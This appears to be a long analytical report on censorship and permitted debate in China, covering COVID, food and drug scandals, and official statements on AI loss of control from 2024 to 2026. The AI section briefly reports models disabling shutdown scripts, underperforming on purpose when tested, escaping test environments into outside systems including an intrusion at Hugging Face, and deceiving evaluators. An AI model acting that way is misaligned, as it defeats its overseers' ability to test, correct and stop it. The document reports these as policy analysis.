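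Wealth and family connections did not protect Ren Zhiqiang either after he blamed Xi. Ren, a retired property developer whose father had been a senior official, circulated an essay about the epidemic that compared an unnamed leader to a clown. Friends reported him missing on 12 March. In September a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for corruption, much as a Guangzhou court had used financial charges against newspaper managers in 2004.

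The epidemic was still a permitted subject a year after officials opened discussion of it. In January 2021, Chinese cinemas were showing an approved documentary about the lockdown of Wuhan. But the events of the three weeks before 20 January 2020 had largely disappeared from the public account.

### A policy that belonged to one man

On 28 January 2020 Xi told the head of the WHO that he had been personally directing the response, but Xinhua altered the quotation when it reported the meeting. By 3 February WeChat was blocking messages that combined "personally" with "emperor", or with "someone", a code word for Xi. On 15 February, eight days after Li's death, the Party published Xi's speech of 3 February, in which he said he had set requirements for controlling the disease as early as 7 January. The South China Morning Post described the release as part of an effort to rally support. But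 the speech also implied that Xi had been in charge during the cover-up. Time (2020) noted that state media's reports from 7 January mentioned no remarks by Xi on the virus, and PBS pointed out that people could now ask why he had not warned them sooner.

For the next two years this looked like a good trade-off. Mass testing, strict quarantine and local lockdowns kept deaths in China very low, and most Chinese led fairly normal lives, while hundreds of thousands of people died in the United States. The Party presented zero-COVID as proof that its system was better. Much of the public agreed, so some of the hostility to critics was sincere.

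Zhang Wenhong headed the infectious diseases department at a leading Shanghai hospital and was probably the country's most popular doctor. In late July 2021, during an outbreak of the more contagious Delta variant, he wrote on Weibo that the world would have to learn to coexist with the virus. He did not ask the government to drop its controls. In early August Gao Qiang, a former health minister who had announced Beijing's true SARS figures in April 2003, attacked the idea of coexistence in an article published through *People's Daily*. Nationalist users called Zhang a traitor and accused him of plagiarising his doctoral thesis. His university investigated and cleared him, and he kept his post. A schoolteacher in Jiangxi province was detained for 15 days for suggesting in an online comment that one city might try coexistence.

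The more infectious Omicron variant made the policy far more disruptive. In spring 2022 Shanghai confined 25 million people to their homes for about two months, and some ran short of food or could not get medical treatment. In April internet users reposted "Voices of April", a six-minute video of residents' recorded pleas, faster than censors could delete it. On 5 May the Politburo Standing Committee, with Xi presiding, ordered officials to fight all words and deeds that "distort, question or deny" the country's epidemic policy. Outright opposition was already dangerous, and the order now targeted expressions of doubt as well.

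Platforms applied the order to prominent people. Tong Zhiwei, a professor of constitutional law in Shanghai, publicly argued on 8 May that the city had no legal power to force residents into quarantine centres, and Weibo silenced his account. On 10 May the head of the WHO, whose praise Chinese media had often quoted in 2020, called zero-COVID unsustainable. Censors removed his remarks from Weibo and WeChat, including a post by the United Nations' account.

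The health authorities repeatedly told local governments not to add their own restrictions, and in June they published a list of nine forbidden practices. People could therefore still denounce a county that sealed residents' doors or blocked travellers from low-risk areas, but they could not say that the county was doing so because Beijing punished officials for outbreaks and seldom for excessive caution.

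A leader's personal ownership of a policy closes debate in this way because criticism of the policy no longer helps him. In Lorentzen's model, reporting on lower officials helps the centre, which can dismiss them, as it did when it replaced the Party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan in February 2020. If the leader's own policy has failed, nobody can be dismissed for it and the report is only an embarrassment. Moderators then have a reason to delete criticism of local officials too. Suppose 95 of 100 complaints about a lockdown are aimed at a rude neighbourhood official and five at Xi, and a moderator can't always tell which is which. She could lose her job for missing one of the five, but nobody will punish her for deleting all 100.

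Xi's personal stake in zero-COVID doesn't explain everything. He had also taken a personal position on GM food, and people argued about it for years, but he had asked for both boldness and caution, and nobody had to change their behaviour while the argument went on. Zero-COVID had a single target that anyone could check, and it would fail if people stopped obeying. It also came under strain just before the Party congress of October 2022, at which Xi was to receive a third term. Censors would have been strict about almost any subject at that time.

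### The protests and the reversal

On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block killed ten people in Urumqi, the capital of the Xinjiang region, where many residents had been under lockdown for more than three months. Many people believed that barriers had stopped residents from escaping and fire engines from getting close. Officials denied it, and one said that some residents had been poor at saving themselves. Crowds protested in Urumqi the next day, then in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and other cities and on dozens of campuses. Many held up blank sheets of paper to protest censorship. In Shanghai some shouted for Xi and the Party to step down.

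Weibo removed references to the rallies from search results for the streets where they took place, and police checked phones for foreign apps and later detained participants. On 29 November an official of the national disease control agency said that the public was complaining about crude enforcement by local governments rather than about the policy. This recast protests against Xi's policy as the one complaint that was already allowed. On 7 December the government dropped most of its controls.

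The protests probably hastened the decision, but they cannot be the only reason for it. Infections were rising in many cities before the fire, local governments were running out of money for testing, and the authorities had already loosened some rules in mid-November. The speed of the change shows one way the earlier silence did harm. Only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster dose, and hospitals and pharmacies had little time to prepare. Experts who wanted to discuss an orderly exit in 2021 and 2022 could not do so openly, though no one can know whether the government would have listened to them.

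Xi offered no public explanation. According to EU officials, he told the president of the European Council on 1 December that the protesters were mainly students, frustrated after three years of the pandemic. In his New Year address he said it was natural for people in a big country to hold different views on the same issue, though saying so about zero-COVID in May would have been dangerous.

When the policy changed, so did the opinions that censors punished. In early January 2023, Weibo suspended or banned 1,120 accounts for attacking experts, scholars and medical workers, the Associated Press reported. Many users had been angry with health experts who had defended the lockdowns and now called Omicron mild. A user could thus lose an account for questioning the controls in May 2022 or for questioning their removal in January 2023.

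### Counting the dead

The next restriction was on which deaths counted as COVID deaths. On 20 December 2022 a health official explained that China would count only deaths from respiratory failure caused by the virus, so an infected patient who died of a heart attack would be left out. Crematoria in Beijing were working day and night, but the official toll for the first month after the reversal was a few dozen. On 14 January, after complaints from the WHO, the government announced 59,938 deaths in hospitals between 8 December and 12 January. Only 5,503 of these met the December definition.

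Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle later estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January. They based the estimate on obituaries published by Chinese universities and internet searches for funeral-related words, so it is rough, with a range of about 0.7 to 4.4 million. It includes deaths at home as well as in hospital, which partly explains why it is higher than the official figure.

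People could mention that a grandparent had died, and many did, but the authorities were less tolerant of attempts to count the deaths. In January 2023 the CAC announced a campaign for the Spring Festival holiday against epidemic rumours and "gloomy" sentiment. In July Zhejiang province published a table on its website showing that cremations in the first quarter had risen by more than 70 percent, to 171,000, and then removed it. By then the leadership had declared a "decisive victory" over the epidemic and called it a miracle in human history, a claim that would have been hard to sustain alongside a published death count.

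### COVID memory in 2025 and 2026

The government still talks about the pandemic when doing so supports its position. In April 2025 it published a white paper that praised China's response and suggested that the virus might have come from the United States. Li Wenliang's last Weibo post stayed online for years, and strangers wrote to him there about their exams, illnesses and bad days. The authorities seem to have tolerated such private grief as long as it remained scattered.

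In January 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced Chen Pinlin, who had made a documentary about the November 2022 protests, to three and a half years in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". Amnesty International's *Grave concerns for life of detained journalist* (2026) says that repression of people who had reported on the pandemic intensified after the protests.

Zhang Zhan left prison on 13 May 2024, at the end of her four-year term. She began speaking up online for other activists and in August travelled to the north-western province of Gansu to help one of them, according to *张展 Zhang Zhan*, an entry in the human rights groups' database Prisoners of Conscience Data, Mainland China. Police arrested her again on 28 August. Prosecutors accused her of posting false information on Twitter and YouTube that seriously damaged the country's image. On 19 September 2025, after a hearing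 of about four hours, a Shanghai court sentenced her to another four years on the same charge as before. CPJ's *Zhang Zhan* also records the sentence. Reporters Without Borders says the authorities kept out diplomats from at least seven countries. China Digital Times could not establish whether she had a lawyer in court.

Her second conviction is weaker evidence about COVID than it may appear, because the only accusation by prosecutors that the database reports concerns her posts on foreign platforms. She might have gone back to prison even if nobody in China had objected to discussion of Wuhan. But her first conviction led the police to watch her from the day of her release.

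Her lawyers have been trying to see her ever since, and the prison turned them away again in March 2026. In May, Amnesty International described her condition as life-threatening after a long hunger strike and serious stomach illness. In July, she won a human rights prize named after Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel laureate who died in Chinese custody in 2017. The database's entry for her, last updated on 27 August 2026, lists her in Shanghai Women's Prison, where she served her first sentence.

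## 2024 and 2025: Cooking oil, generic medicines and poisoned kindergarten meals

Between July 2024 and July 2025, three scandals over food and medicine set off angry public debates in China. Censorship was tighter than during the melamine scandal of 2008, but officials still let people complain in all three cases. But in the first two, restrictions began within about nine days and fell hardest on people who used public data to find out more than officials had announced.

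### Fuel tankers that carried cooking oil

On 2 July 2024 *Beijing News*, a newspaper under the city's propaganda office, published a report of more than 5,000 words by Han Futao on how China transports cooking oil. In the part translated by China Media Project (2024), a tanker left a plant in the north-western region of Ningxia on 16 May carrying a chemical oil made from coal, which it unloaded two days later at a port in Hebei province. On 21 May it loaded nearly 32 tons of soybean oil at a factory near Beijing, without the tank having been washed. A driver told the newspaper that this was an "open secret" in the trade. The only national standard for transporting cooking oil in bulk was voluntary. The report also implicated Sinograin, the state company that manages China's grain reserves.

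Such reports had become rare. *Quality Journalism in China Is Not Dead* (Fang, 2024) cites a count in which investigative stories in *Southern Metropolis Daily* fell from 169 in 2011 to six in 2019. The timing was also odd, because the Party's Central Committee was due to open a major policy meeting, the Third Plenum, on 15 July. Asia News Network's *Report on cooking oil transported in fuel tanker trucks* quotes Alfred Wu, a political economist in Singapore, who found it puzzling that the story had appeared so close to the plenum and that discussion continued without strong censorship.

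State media joined the criticism on 8 July by attacking Sinograin, and *People's Daily* condemned the practice the same week. Internet users shared Xi Jinping's 2013 warning that people would question the Party's fitness to govern if it could not keep food safe. He gave it at the same conference where he set out his position on genetically modified crops. Critics of the tankers could therefore quote the general secretary and the Party's newspaper.

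On 9 July a video-maker called Gao Jianli went further than the press. He worked out the number plate of one of the tankers and looked up its movements over the previous six months on a public logistics app. According to Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin 182* (2024), the tanker had crossed eight provinces carrying cooking oil and liquefied coal. Gao's video drew a million views in 12 hours. Within a day or two, the app's operator stopped letting the public track trucks, citing a system upgrade. On 11 July the video disappeared from Bilibili, where he had posted it.

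Other material disappeared that month. China Digital Times reported that censors had removed a business newspaper's article about the app's sudden change. A *Caixin* report about ships that carried both edible oil and chemicals also vanished, and Weibo blocked at least six hashtags. On 12 July Radio Free Asia reported that Han's Weibo account was gone and that searches combining his name with his newspaper's name returned nothing.

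The first known restriction thus came nine days after the report and three days after state media took up the subject. The approaching plenum may explain the timing, but it explains less well why these particular items were deleted. Most of them extended the scandal to earlier journeys, to shipping, or to the question of who had cut off the data. Ordinary anger was still visible online after the plenum, and in late July users were writing that they cared more about coal in their cooking oil than about the Paris Olympics.

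The central government published its findings on 25 August. Investigators confirmed the newspaper's main facts but found only two contaminated truckloads, about 68 tons in all. People had bought and used 21.6 tons, a processor had turned 11 tons into animal feed, and officials had seized the rest. Caixin's *Multiple Individuals, Companies Punished Over Tainted Vegetable Oil Scandal* (2024) reported that the authorities punished ten people and seven companies. The Tianjin branch of a Sinograin subsidiary received the largest fine, 2.86 million yuan (about $400,000). The officials to be held accountable were in Xingtai, the Hebei city where the trucks were registered.

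Sixth Tone's *Cooking Oil Scandal* (2024) described the announcement as an attempt to close the matter. Investigators said a nationwide check had found no similar cases, which is hard to reconcile with the practice being an "open secret". The practice may have been less common than the driver thought, but outsiders could no longer use the tracking data to verify that.

Fang calls the official report perfunctory and contrasts it with the reforms that followed the milk scandal. This is a little harsh. *China Media Revealed Contamination of Edible Oils with Residual Chemical Oils* (Bao, 2024) reports that on 28 October the government issued a national standard for transporting edible oil in bulk. The standard addressed one of Han's specific complaints, though it was a much smaller reform than the 2009 food safety law.

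Han kept his job, though some users had feared he was detained. Sima Nan, an ultranationalist commentator, had called for an investigation of him and hinted without evidence at "hostile foreign forces". Han, unlike Gao, worked for licensed state media, which Fang describes as a "bulletproof cage" that limits what reporters can investigate but gives them some protection when they publish.

### Doctors question the cheapest medicines

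China's public hospitals get most of their medicines through central procurement, a system of tenders introduced in 2018. Manufacturers bid to supply about 70 percent of what the hospitals expect to use in a year, and the lowest prices tend to win. Most winners make generics, copies of brand-name drugs with the same active ingredient. According to the BBC's *'Ineffective' generic drugs fuel rare public anger in China*, the government says the system saved more than $50 billion in its first five years. In the December 2024 round, one company won with a bid of less than one US cent per aspirin tablet.

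Patients had been complaining online since the autumn about a generic antibiotic. In January 2025 Zheng Minhua, a department head at a Shanghai hospital, described in a filmed interview blood pressure that did not fall and anaesthetised patients who did not sleep. He and 19 other members of Shanghai's political advisory body, most of them from the medical sector, submitted a proposal to its annual session of 14 to 17 January. They wrote that some drugs bought in bulk worked unreliably, sometimes even at higher doses, and that doctors had no say in the matter. Lu Changlin, a cardiologist on the equivalent body in Beijing, made a similar proposal, which even the Party-owned Global Times reported.

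The National Healthcare Security Administration, which runs public health insurance and the tenders, responded quickly. It said on 19 January that it attached great importance to the concerns, and then sent a team to Shanghai. The doctors belonged to advisory bodies, whose members are supposed to raise such problems, so the authority could welcome their criticism more easily than the same criticism from a patients' group.

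On 24 January Xia Zhimin, a doctor in Hangzhou, published a different kind of criticism. He had looked through published data on China's approved generics and found several whose test results matched the original drug's exactly. RealTime Mandarin quotes him on three widely used drugs that matched to the second decimal place. Before a generic goes on sale, its maker usually has to show that it is equivalent to the original. Volunteers take both drugs, and researchers measure how much of each reaches the blood and how fast. The results should be close, but they are averages of measurements in people, so they will hardly ever be identical. If the original reaches an average peak of 41.37 units, for example, a good copy might reach 40.12 or 43.05.

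This charge was against another agency, the National Medical Products Administration, which approves drugs. The agency blamed editing errors, which may explain some cases. Caixin's *Discrepancies Persist in Generic Drug Approval Data Despite Regulators' Efforts* (2025) traced discrepancies in two drugs handled by one research company to what was probably an outdated template. But the agency's drug evaluation centre closed its approval data to the public for more than two weeks, and some errors remained when it reopened them. Censors removed Xia's article from WeChat. By 28 January, according to a headline by Carter (2025) for China Digital Times, a whistleblower in the affair had deleted a Weibo account.

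Closing the database had the same effect as the acts that count as restrictions in the other cases, though it is not one of them. It is also the first step with a known date, no more than nine days after the insurance authority's statement. Much of the Weibo discussion of Zheng's interview also disappeared, as did a popular podcaster's attack on the shortage of imported drugs. The BBC could not tell who had removed some of the most popular posts, and their authors may have taken some down themselves.

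The insurance authority published its findings on 9 February. *Study says generic drugs are as effective as branded ones* (Wang, 2025) reports that the authority found the generics worked as well as the originals and attributed the doubts mainly to isolated cases and subjective impressions. Users could still object, and one wrote on Weibo that he would have no complaints if patients were allowed to buy brand-name drugs themselves. State-owned *China News Weekly* interviewed medical professionals about Xia's findings, and *Caixin*'s English edition continued to examine the data after his article had disappeared. As with the tankers, licensed media had more freedom to report than an individual who had found the same thing.

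Zheng and the other advisers are not known to have suffered for speaking, and they got part of what they wanted. China Policy's *NHSA 'anti-involution' in drug procurement* describes a later round in which hospitals could request a particular brand, including Pfizer's original version of a blood pressure drug, instead of only naming the ingredient. The authority also put less weight on the lowest price. It had its own reasons, because the change was part of a wider campaign against ruinous price competition, officially called "anti-involution", but the doctors had also complained about ruinous prices.

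In March 2025 Party investigators announced a case against Chen Shifei, who ran drug approvals at the regulator from 2018 to 2022. They gave no details, so any connection with Xia's findings is a guess.

### The kindergarten in Tianshui

On 1 July 2025 officials in Tianshui, a city in Gansu province, received reports of abnormal lead levels in the blood of children at Peixin Kindergarten, a private school with 251 pupils. A week later they announced that 235 children were being treated in hospital after eating date cakes and sausage buns. Police said kitchen staff had coloured the food with decorative paint. The principal and the main investor had told them to use it because brighter meals would look better online.

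The explanation was correct but left out the officials. Parents had to rely on blood tests from a local hospital and the province's disease control centre, and these had given wrong results. As anger grew, Gansu put its Party secretary and governor in charge of a new inquiry, which Caixin's *China Province Elevates Probe Into Kindergarten Lead-Poisoning Scandal* (2025) called unusually high-level for a local food case. *Internet reshapes government-public dialogue, experts urge balanced approach to responsiveness* (Chen, 2025), published in *China Daily* on 17 July, noted that local governments had been handling several recent scandals in this way, by moving the investigation up a level. It also quoted a Tsinghua University researcher who said that policy must not blindly follow online opinion.

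The province published its report on 20 July. Investigators had found bribery, lax inspections and a cover-up. The disease control centre had tested 267 children and staff, but the person in charge had broken procedures so badly that the results were distorted. The hospital had also falsified results. Police had arrested six people, including the principal. Another 17 faced disciplinary investigation, and 10 more officials faced formal accountability proceedings, according to China Daily. China Digital Times called the report "unusually frank" and said it confirmed some of the public's worst suspicions.

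No propaganda order or wave of deletions about Tianshui is known, but few orders leak now, so some may well have existed. People argued about the case online for weeks, at least until the report came out. Officials also had less to suppress than in the other two cases, because the culprits were a private school and local offices, and the province's leaders gained by exposing them. Nobody is known to have published evidence that the problem was wider than the authorities admitted, as Gao did in the tanker case.

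Experts were still careful. A political scientist quoted in The Star's *Chinese lead poisoning scandal raises fresh questions over local governance* (2025) said that local officials "try to avoid taking responsibility", but he would not give his name, even though the provincial government had just criticized them much more harshly.

### Hospitals and cabbages in 2026

Han Futao published another exposé in *Beijing News* in early February 2026. He had gone undercover in private psychiatric hospitals in Hubei province and found that they recruited healthy people, many of them elderly, with offers of free care in order to bill the state insurance fund for treatment they never gave. Some staff tied disobedient patients to their beds. According to Zhang's *The Fake Patients of Xiangyang*, state media sharply criticised the hospitals and police detained 14 executives. On 13 February, investigators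 confirmed widespread fraud but said they had found no evidence for one of Han's main findings, that the hospitals had admitted people without mental disorders. Internet users asked how anyone inside a psychiatric hospital could prove that he was sane. Hu Xijin, a prominent nationalist commentator, praised Han but took the result as a warning to journalists to be careful with accusations.

Two independent journalists, Liu Hu and Wu Yingjiao, fared much worse that same month. Police detained them on 1 February, days after the pair accused a local official of corruption. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ calls for release of 2 Chinese journalists held after reporting* (2026) says Chengdu police were investigating them for "making false accusations" and "illegal business operations". The comparison supports Fang's idea of the cage, but imperfectly, because accusing an official by name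 is riskier than accusing private hospitals.

A blogger exposed the largest food scandal of 2026. On 22 August he posted a video from Kangbao county, Hebei, of cabbages that a wholesaler had dipped in formaldehyde, a carcinogen, to keep them fresh in transit. The county confirmed it the same day (Global Times, *Hebei local authorities confirm online reports of wholesaler using formaldehyde*, 2026), and central agencies ordered an investigation the next day. By 29 August three suspects were in criminal detention. The blogger had no press card. Like Gao, he had found a new fact, but he had exposed a vegetable trader rather than a supplier to a state company.

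No restriction on the cabbage story is known, but the story is too recent for that to mean much. Radio Free Asia pointed out that reporters had exposed the same practice in 2012 and asked why food safety still depended on such reporting. Premier Li Qiang called for stricter supervision "from farm to table" that week without mentioning cabbages. Officials were meanwhile tightly controlling news about a disaster in Tibet, according to Il Foglio's *From formaldehyde to Tibet, China’s grip on information is a tool of power* (2026), so the openness about cabbages did not reflect a general relaxation of censorship.

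## 2024 to 2026: Official statements on AI loss of control and the discussion that followed

SARS, melamine and smog had each made people ill before officials let the press discuss them. AI loss of control is still mostly a danger that specialists predict, and Chinese regulators wrote about it before most of the public had heard of it. Xi Jinping, China's most powerful official, raised it on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He may not have opened a debate, however, because experts had already been discussing the subject for years without any known interference.

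### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

Party leaders had long called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, found that the context suggested the phrase was about national security and China's control over its own technology, and had little to do with whether engineers could stop a system from misbehaving. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that "controllable" (可控) can also refer to political control or a preference for domestic suppliers.

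"Loss of control" (失控) entered official policy through TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the guidance of the internet regulator, the CAC. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the framework said it could not be ruled out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

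Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to this scenario. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), which an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival. The frameworks are guidance and do not bind companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without issuing new laws.

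Xi took longer to speak of loss of control. In April 2025 he told a Politburo study session that AI brought "unprecedented" risks, and he asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found this much more specific than earlier policy statements. But Helen Toner of Georgetown University, writing in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, was struck by how little the message had changed. In January 2026 Xi warned another study session about losing control of future technologies in general. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

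Nine days later, in Shanghai, he spoke of loss of control in connection with AI itself, which he is not known to have done before. He said AI should always remain under human control and told officials to watch both "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), meaning those that come from the technology and those that follow from its spread through society. He also called for new laws and for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies.

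Two months later, TC260 went further in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The preface describes a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势) in AI and attributes it partly to recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. It calls for attention and vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

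The framework also has a box on unexpected behaviour. It reports that some models have disabled shutdown scripts so that they could keep working, some have deliberately done worse on a task after detecting that they were being tested, and others have broken out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The box names no companies, but the last example resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models.

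### What analysts think the words mean

Arcesati did not think the Shanghai speech showed that China's leaders were worried about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal had broadened "human control" to include preserving human judgment and power in general. But she thought the phrase "inherent risks" might reflect a new concern about flaws in the models themselves.

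In the same DigiChina discussion, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a subtle but meaningful shift. Leaders used to mention safety near the end of a speech, if at all, but Xi had now given it a prominent place. She connected this to the progress of Chinese models, since a country close to the frontier gains more from showing foreigners that it shares their concerns. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

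Visitors to the conference reported mixed evidence. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo recalls a leading AI safety researcher joking that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". But Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese AI companies' priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

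The disagreement began before the speech. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had argued that the official term for AI safety (人工智能安全) was beginning to include international concerns, including existential risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urged caution about whether Chinese and international concerns were converging. The word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so the term can cover both a model that resists being switched off and a chatbot that discusses the 1989 crackdown.

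Framework 3.0 settles part of this argument, because its list of inherent risks includes models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. Alignment researchers worry about these same behaviours, so TC260 clearly understands the strict sense of loss of control. But the document also counts illegal output and foreign export restrictions as AI safety risks, and it uses 失控 for a single machine that malfunctions in an automated warehouse. It also calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). The document doesn't show how much of this Xi had in mind when he used the word.

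### Whether the subject needed opening

In this report, a debate counts as an opening only if its subject was sensitive beforehand. There is no known propaganda directive, wave of deletions, search block or arrest from before 2026 aimed at discussion of AI loss of control. That alone would prove little, because so few orders leak now, but there is also plenty of evidence that people could discuss the subject.

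Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as early as 2015. The Carnegie Endowment describes a later paper and lectures by another prominent scientist, Gao Wen, as an early sign that some of China's most influential researchers were thinking about catastrophic risks. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, includes a statement that AI could cause human extinction in the long term. The collection shows that people could express such views, but not how common the views were, because MIRI was looking for encouraging quotations.

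In 2025 the discussion reached institutions close to the government. That November, a think tank under the industry ministry published a 58-page report, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. The think tank ranked loss of control as a "medium-low" priority, judging that the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. The same month, experts working for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, discussed loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence and proposed international emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment.

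Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wanted the State Council to have the power to suspend development of specific AI technologies that threatened human survival. He also called China's existing AI rules fragmented and poorly enforced. He wrote this in an academic journal, which reaches fewer people than a newspaper column, but he was criticising national policy and nobody is known to have punished him. Gizmodo reported that Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, had spoken negatively in public about what AI could do to society.

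In April 2025 a group of American forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario that included a coup against the Chinese Communist Party and Chinese AI systems that betray it. People in China could open the website without special software. Superintelligence was evidently an acceptable subject for Chinese-language accounts of the scenario, but the fall of the Party was not. These accounts left out the coup and the betrayal, though it is not known whether censors or the writers themselves removed them.

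Xi's speech therefore gave more standing to a subject that was already permitted. Even a cautious editor who had never read TC260's frameworks now knew that it was safe to print the word 失控 ("loss of control") next to "AI". Geopolitechs had found in 2025 that academics were debating AI governance intensely but had little influence on policy. After July 2026, those academics could at least quote Xi on the subject.

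### What people said after July

On 9 August the business website Sina Finance published *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (余华莘, 2026), a column for general readers on human extinction, runaway superintelligence and a possible "intelligence explosion". It relied almost entirely on Western research and forecasts. The writer said that safety measures were lagging seriously behind AI's abilities, but did not specify whose measures.

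Specialists also found the subject useful when writing for foreign readers. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argued in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) that China and the United States were starting to agree on the importance of AI safety. The article, first published in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, cited recent public remarks by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and by Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Zhipu. Both had spoken of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, and had stressed safety testing and responsible deployment.

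State media soon reported much starker warnings. On 10 September *Guangming Online*, a Party-run website, carried a *Global Times* report with a headline about an American researcher's "doomsday warning". The report said that three researchers at the American company Anthropic feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade, but that they did not consider the danger imminent (translated in Cowhig 2026, *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*).

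Company leaders used the subject for their own purposes. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "feel the risks" too. Thorbecke (2026) quotes him in the column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* and treats his remarks as a sign of how badly the global debate has gone. The column also mentions a DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang Wenfeng, that calls the behaviour of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) potentially "untrustworthy".

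It is hard to say how much of this followed from Xi's speech. The intrusion at Hugging Face happened in the same month, Anthropic's researchers were in the news worldwide in September, and a summit between Xi and Donald Trump was approaching with AI on its agenda. Chinese newspapers would probably have covered these events even without the speech. No one has published a count of Chinese posts about loss of control before and after 17 July, and even with one, it would be hard to separate the effect of the speech from that of the other events.

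### Liu Shengyu's post

At DeepSeek, Liu Shengyu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI models run efficiently on chips. On 13 September he published a post on his WeChat blog about how people might live alongside AI more capable than they are. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates much of it. Liu expected that within a year AI would write kernels as well as he did. He wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged a model's training, other companies would carry on and end his career anyway, so he had no choice but to join the "arms race".

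Early in the post, he says AI could take society towards either communism or the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game in which a few corporations hold most of the power. He writes one sentence on the first possibility, about rising living standards, and then breaks off: "let's stop here; I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise".

Liu stopped while speculating about communism, which is the Party's official goal and which the Party prefers to define itself. He then wrote at length about people losing their skills and humanity destroying itself. His remark may have been a joke. If he meant it seriously, he thought the risky subject was political theory rather than the dangers of AI.

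The post passed 100,000 views in two days, according to the Korean report *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (박, 2026). Most of the attention went to Liu's statement that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. In a follow-up on 15 September, he wrote that attacking Anthropic had not been his purpose. The original was still online on 18 September, and by then several prominent outlets, including the state-owned business news service Yicai, had covered it sympathetically. Zhang adds that DeepSeek neither supported the post nor asked Liu to remove it.

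Commenters on sites popular with Chinese engineers overwhelmingly supported Liu. Some said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was just being alarmist, and others called his company "techno-fascist". The post began as a Chinese engineer's doubts about his own work but became popular as an attack on an American company, which probably made it easier to leave up. A post by a DeepSeek employee comparing a Chinese company to Hitler would be a much better test of what censors allow, but nobody is known to have written one.

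### The rejection of a slowdown

On 12 September, the day before Liu's post, Amodei published an essay proposing that companies and governments slow development of the most advanced AI to gain time for safety work. He said this would require China's cooperation. He also urged the United States to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones.

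On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed the proposal as "fearmongering" (Lim, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, 2026). *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold China back in an editorial (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). Only days earlier, *Global Times* had reported the Anthropic researchers' fears of extinction. In the editorial, it did not deny the danger and argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase "risks of loss of control".

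So Chinese officials objected to the remedy and to who was offering it. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Any Chinese government would have struggled to accept a plan that came with tighter chip controls, so the refusal is weak evidence of whether China would consider restraint on other terms. Zhou Hui and the World Internet Conference's experts had both proposed powers to stop dangerous AI work, but these would be held by the Chinese government or by international bodies in which China has a say.

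Arguing for a general slowdown is now awkward in China. Since September, a scholar who does so risks sounding like a supporter of an American plan that the foreign ministry has publicly condemned, and most scholars can foresee the consequences. No such argument is known to have been deleted.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September that raised different fears. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that he named six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. He began with political security, warning that hostile forces could use fake audio, fake video and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could set off unrest. He also thought advanced American models endangered China's critical infrastructure.

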